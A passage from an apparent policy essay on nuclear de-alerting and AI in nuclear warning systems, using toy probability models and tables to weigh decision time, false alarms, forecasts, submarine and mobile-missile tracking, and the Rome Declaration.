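Hidden de-alerting would reduce mistakes, and a government could begin it alone. In the model from *Analyzing and reducing the risks of inadvertent nuclear war* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), the median risk would fall from 0.9% to about 0.3% a year if both countries stayed off alert whenever relations were calm, because only crises would remain dangerous. But a rival that cannot see the change gets no reassurance from it and has no reason to relax its own forces. Barrett and colleagues add that one side might learn to detect the other's alert level before the other can do the same, so they recommend constantly testing whether alert levels are still hidden. They also stress the need to study the effects on deliberate war before recommending either of the measures they modelled.

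### Seven minutes and an hour

An invented example shows why even an hour would help. Suppose that officers take ten minutes on average to resolve a false alarm, and that the times follow an exponential distribution. The share still unresolved after t minutes is then

P(T > t) = e^(−t/10)

Barrett and colleagues use the same kind of distribution with a shorter average, between one and six minutes and most likely 3.5.

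| Time available | Unresolved, average 10 minutes | Unresolved, average 3.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 74% | 42% |
| 7 minutes | 50% | 14% |
| 15 minutes | 22% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 0.02% |
| 60 minutes | 0.25% | about 1 in 28 million |

The right-hand column shows why the position of submarines matters so much in their model. In a modelled crisis, Russian leaders most likely have no time to decide about a missile from a nearby submarine, so every reading is unresolved. They most likely have 16 minutes for a missile from an American silo, which leaves about 1% of readings unresolved.

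The smooth curve is an assumption, and it probably overstates how many alarms would be resolved within an hour. Most alarms may be easy to resolve and a few very hard. If 90% take four minutes on average and 10% take 64, the overall average is still ten minutes, but 3.9% remain unresolved after an hour, about 16 times as many as in the table. A delay of a day would allow time to resolve nearly all of them. Uncertainty about a false missile track also ends when the predicted time of impact passes without an explosion.

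None of this depends on what caused the alarm. Officers might take longer to doubt a learned classifier than a display with fluctuating numbers, and they might never find out why it erred. But they could still see that no warheads had landed.

Slower forces would also change what governments want from warning software. The value of detecting a launch two seconds sooner almost disappears if nobody plans to act on it for an hour. A commander could make the software more sceptical too. If acting on a false warning costs F and ignoring a real one costs M, it makes sense to act only when the probability of an attack exceeds

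F / (F + M)

A government that relies on launch on warning might think missing a real attack is nine times as bad as launching on a false alarm, which sets the threshold at 10%. If its forces can retaliate after an attack, it might consider the two errors equally bad, which raises the threshold to 50%. (Many people would consider launching on a false alarm far worse than this in both cases.) With the higher threshold, the government could accept a filter that missed more faint launches in return for fewer false alarms. The rate of missed launches, which is hard to test, would also matter less.

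### A forecast with no moment of impact

Time is much less help against a mistaken forecast of hostile intent. Suppose that software puts the chance that a rival has decided to attack at 10%, and that such an attack would be equally likely on any of the next 100 days. After d quiet days the probability is

0.1(1 − d/100) / [0.1(1 − d/100) + 0.9]

One quiet day lowers the estimated probability that the rival is planning an attack from 10% to 9.9%, and 50 quiet days lower it to 5.3%. A quiet hour barely changes it. If the rival raises its alert level after those 50 days, the estimate returns to 10%, assuming that a rival planning an attack is twice as likely to raise its alert level as one that is not. This happens even if the rival was only reacting to precautions that the forecast had prompted, as in the toy model of mutual alerts.

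De-alerting still helps here because leaders who believe the forecast need hours or days to ready their weapons. In that time they can telephone the other government, or an adviser can ask what the forecast is based on. But a forecast of attack is also the most natural reason to cancel de-alerting. Even software that cannot launch anything could recommend a return to high alert, and leaders who followed that recommendation would remove the delay that was supposed to contain the software's mistakes.

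### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

De-alerting is easiest for a government that expects its nuclear forces to survive an attack, and AI-assisted tracking of submarines and mobile missiles could weaken that expectation. Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear risk, convened 20 specialists for its *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Participants warned that AI-enabled surveillance could expose vulnerabilities, threaten the survival of nuclear forces and increase the pressure to decide quickly.

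Faster analysis alone has limits. Suppose a missile launcher drives at up to 30 kilometres an hour. By the time a warhead arrives, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of area π(vt)², where v is its top speed and t is the time since the satellite detected it.

| Analysis time | Missile flight time | Area to search or destroy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 1,260 km² |
| 1 minute | 30 minutes | 750 km² |
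| 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 250 km² |
| 1 minute | 8 minutes | 64 km² |

If the attacker is distant, cutting the analysis from ten minutes to one shrinks the area where the launcher could be by 40%, which still leaves it plenty of room. The reduction is three-quarters if the missile is fired from nearby. Roads and bridges would narrow the search further. An attacker that could follow the launcher continuously and steer the warhead in flight would avoid the uncertainty about where the launcher is, but it would still face the problem Horowitz raises of following every launcher at once.

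Submarines give a government more confidence, but that confidence partly depends on their failures being independent. If an enemy has a 10% chance of finding each of four submarines, and the chances are independent, it finds all four one time in 10,000. If there is also a 1% chance that a new method of analysis reveals the whole class, the risk of losing all four is about 100 times greater. The submarines' own navy may not know whether such a method exists.

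Suspicion alone could therefore block de-alerting. A government can't prove that it has no secret tracking program, so its rival may keep silo missiles on alert as insurance. But the same surveillance could make de-alerting easier to verify by spotting warhead convoys or open silos in satellite images. Pugwash mentions both possibilities and the danger that states will hide things or deliberately mislead the software. An agreement could limit the conflict between verification and the fear of being tracked by allowing cameras at fixed silos and depots but no surveillance of patrol areas.

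### Chicago, Rome and the case for time

Two assemblies of Nobel laureates have discussed AI and nuclear risk together. The first met in Chicago in July 2025 to discuss preventing nuclear war. In its declaration, participants called for more dialogue among states on the scientific, legal and military implications of AI, according to Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

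The second took place at Castel Gandolfo and in Rome from July 14 to 16, 2026, with more than 200 participants, including religious leaders and AI specialists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their Rome Declaration asks for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that "meaningful human control is maintained". It also asks for a halt to the expansion of nuclear arsenals and for new arms control talks. Negotiators face the same difficulty with "reckless" as with "critical" in the American, British and French promise, since a government is unlikely to describe its own software that way.

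Nikita Gryazin, a fellow at the European Leadership Network, makes the link to alert levels more directly in the network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). He writes that the Chicago text contained more specific proposals for human control and decision time. The Rome text, he adds, also supports longer decision times, crisis communications and "fail-safe reviews", in which states check their nuclear forces for weaknesses that could allow unauthorised control or manipulation by AI. In his view, AI can shorten the time for decisions and make it harder to tell a malfunction from manipulated data or a real attack. He therefore argues that governments should give leaders more time through de-alerting, hotlines, military contacts and notice of exercises.

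Gryazin's standard for human control is also more demanding than most official promises. It requires that leaders know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the authority and time to disregard it. No software change can guarantee that time if nuclear forces must launch within minutes.

He groups de-alerting with hotlines because they serve the same purpose, but de-alerting requires a country to give up a military option and a hotline does not. The steps he wants governments to take immediately, such as testing hotlines and updating the rules on exercise notifications, are easier to agree on because they don't include any change in alert levels. These steps would be most useful against false forecasts, which leaders can't check by looking for incoming missiles.

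### Substitutes or complements

If de-alerting makes false warnings less dangerous, does caution about AI still matter? Suppose, in the same invented example, that a serious false warning occurs once in 100 years. Leaders have seven minutes if the forces are on alert and an hour if they are not. The table gives the yearly chance that their time runs out before anyone identifies the mistake. Leaders would not necessarily launch if that happened.

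| Arrangement | Yearly chance that time runs out |
|---|---|
| Forces on alert | 0.5% |
| Forces on alert, safer software halves the false warnings | 0.25% |
| Forces always off alert | 0.0025% |
| Forces off alert, but back on alert for 1 in 10 false warnings | 0.05% |
| The same, but back on alert for 3 in 10 | 0.15% |

De-alerting and safer missile-warning software are partly substitutes. Safer software lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point while forces are on alert, but by almost nothing if they are always off alert. A government that refused to de-alert would therefore have more reason to be strict about its classifiers, while one that had de-alerted could experiment with a new filter at less risk.

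The last two rows show where de-alerting and caution about AI complement each other. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from periods when the forces are back on alert, and false warnings may be more common at such times. Forecasting software that returns forces to alert too readily could triple the risk, even if it never misidentifies a missile. Tracking software could do similar harm if it led a government never to de-alert. Caution about these two uses protects the benefits of de-alerting, whereas caution about classifiers mostly provides the same benefits that de-alerting already does.

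Caution about AI also cannot replace de-alerting. The faults behind the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 could still have occurred even if governments had kept every learning system out of their warning centres. Before the current debate, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, similarly urged governments both to keep checking their warning and command systems for weaknesses to cyberattack and to take American and Russian weapons off "prompt launch" status.

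A rule about re-alerting would probably be the easiest of the combined measures to adopt, because a government could do so without inspections and without revealing its software. The rule could require that no forecast, from software or from analysts, be enough by itself to return forces to high alert, and that a leader first see separate evidence of preparations and ask the other side about them. The rule would be weak in a severe crisis, when frightened leaders can find evidence of preparations almost anywhere, including in the other side's response to their own preparations.
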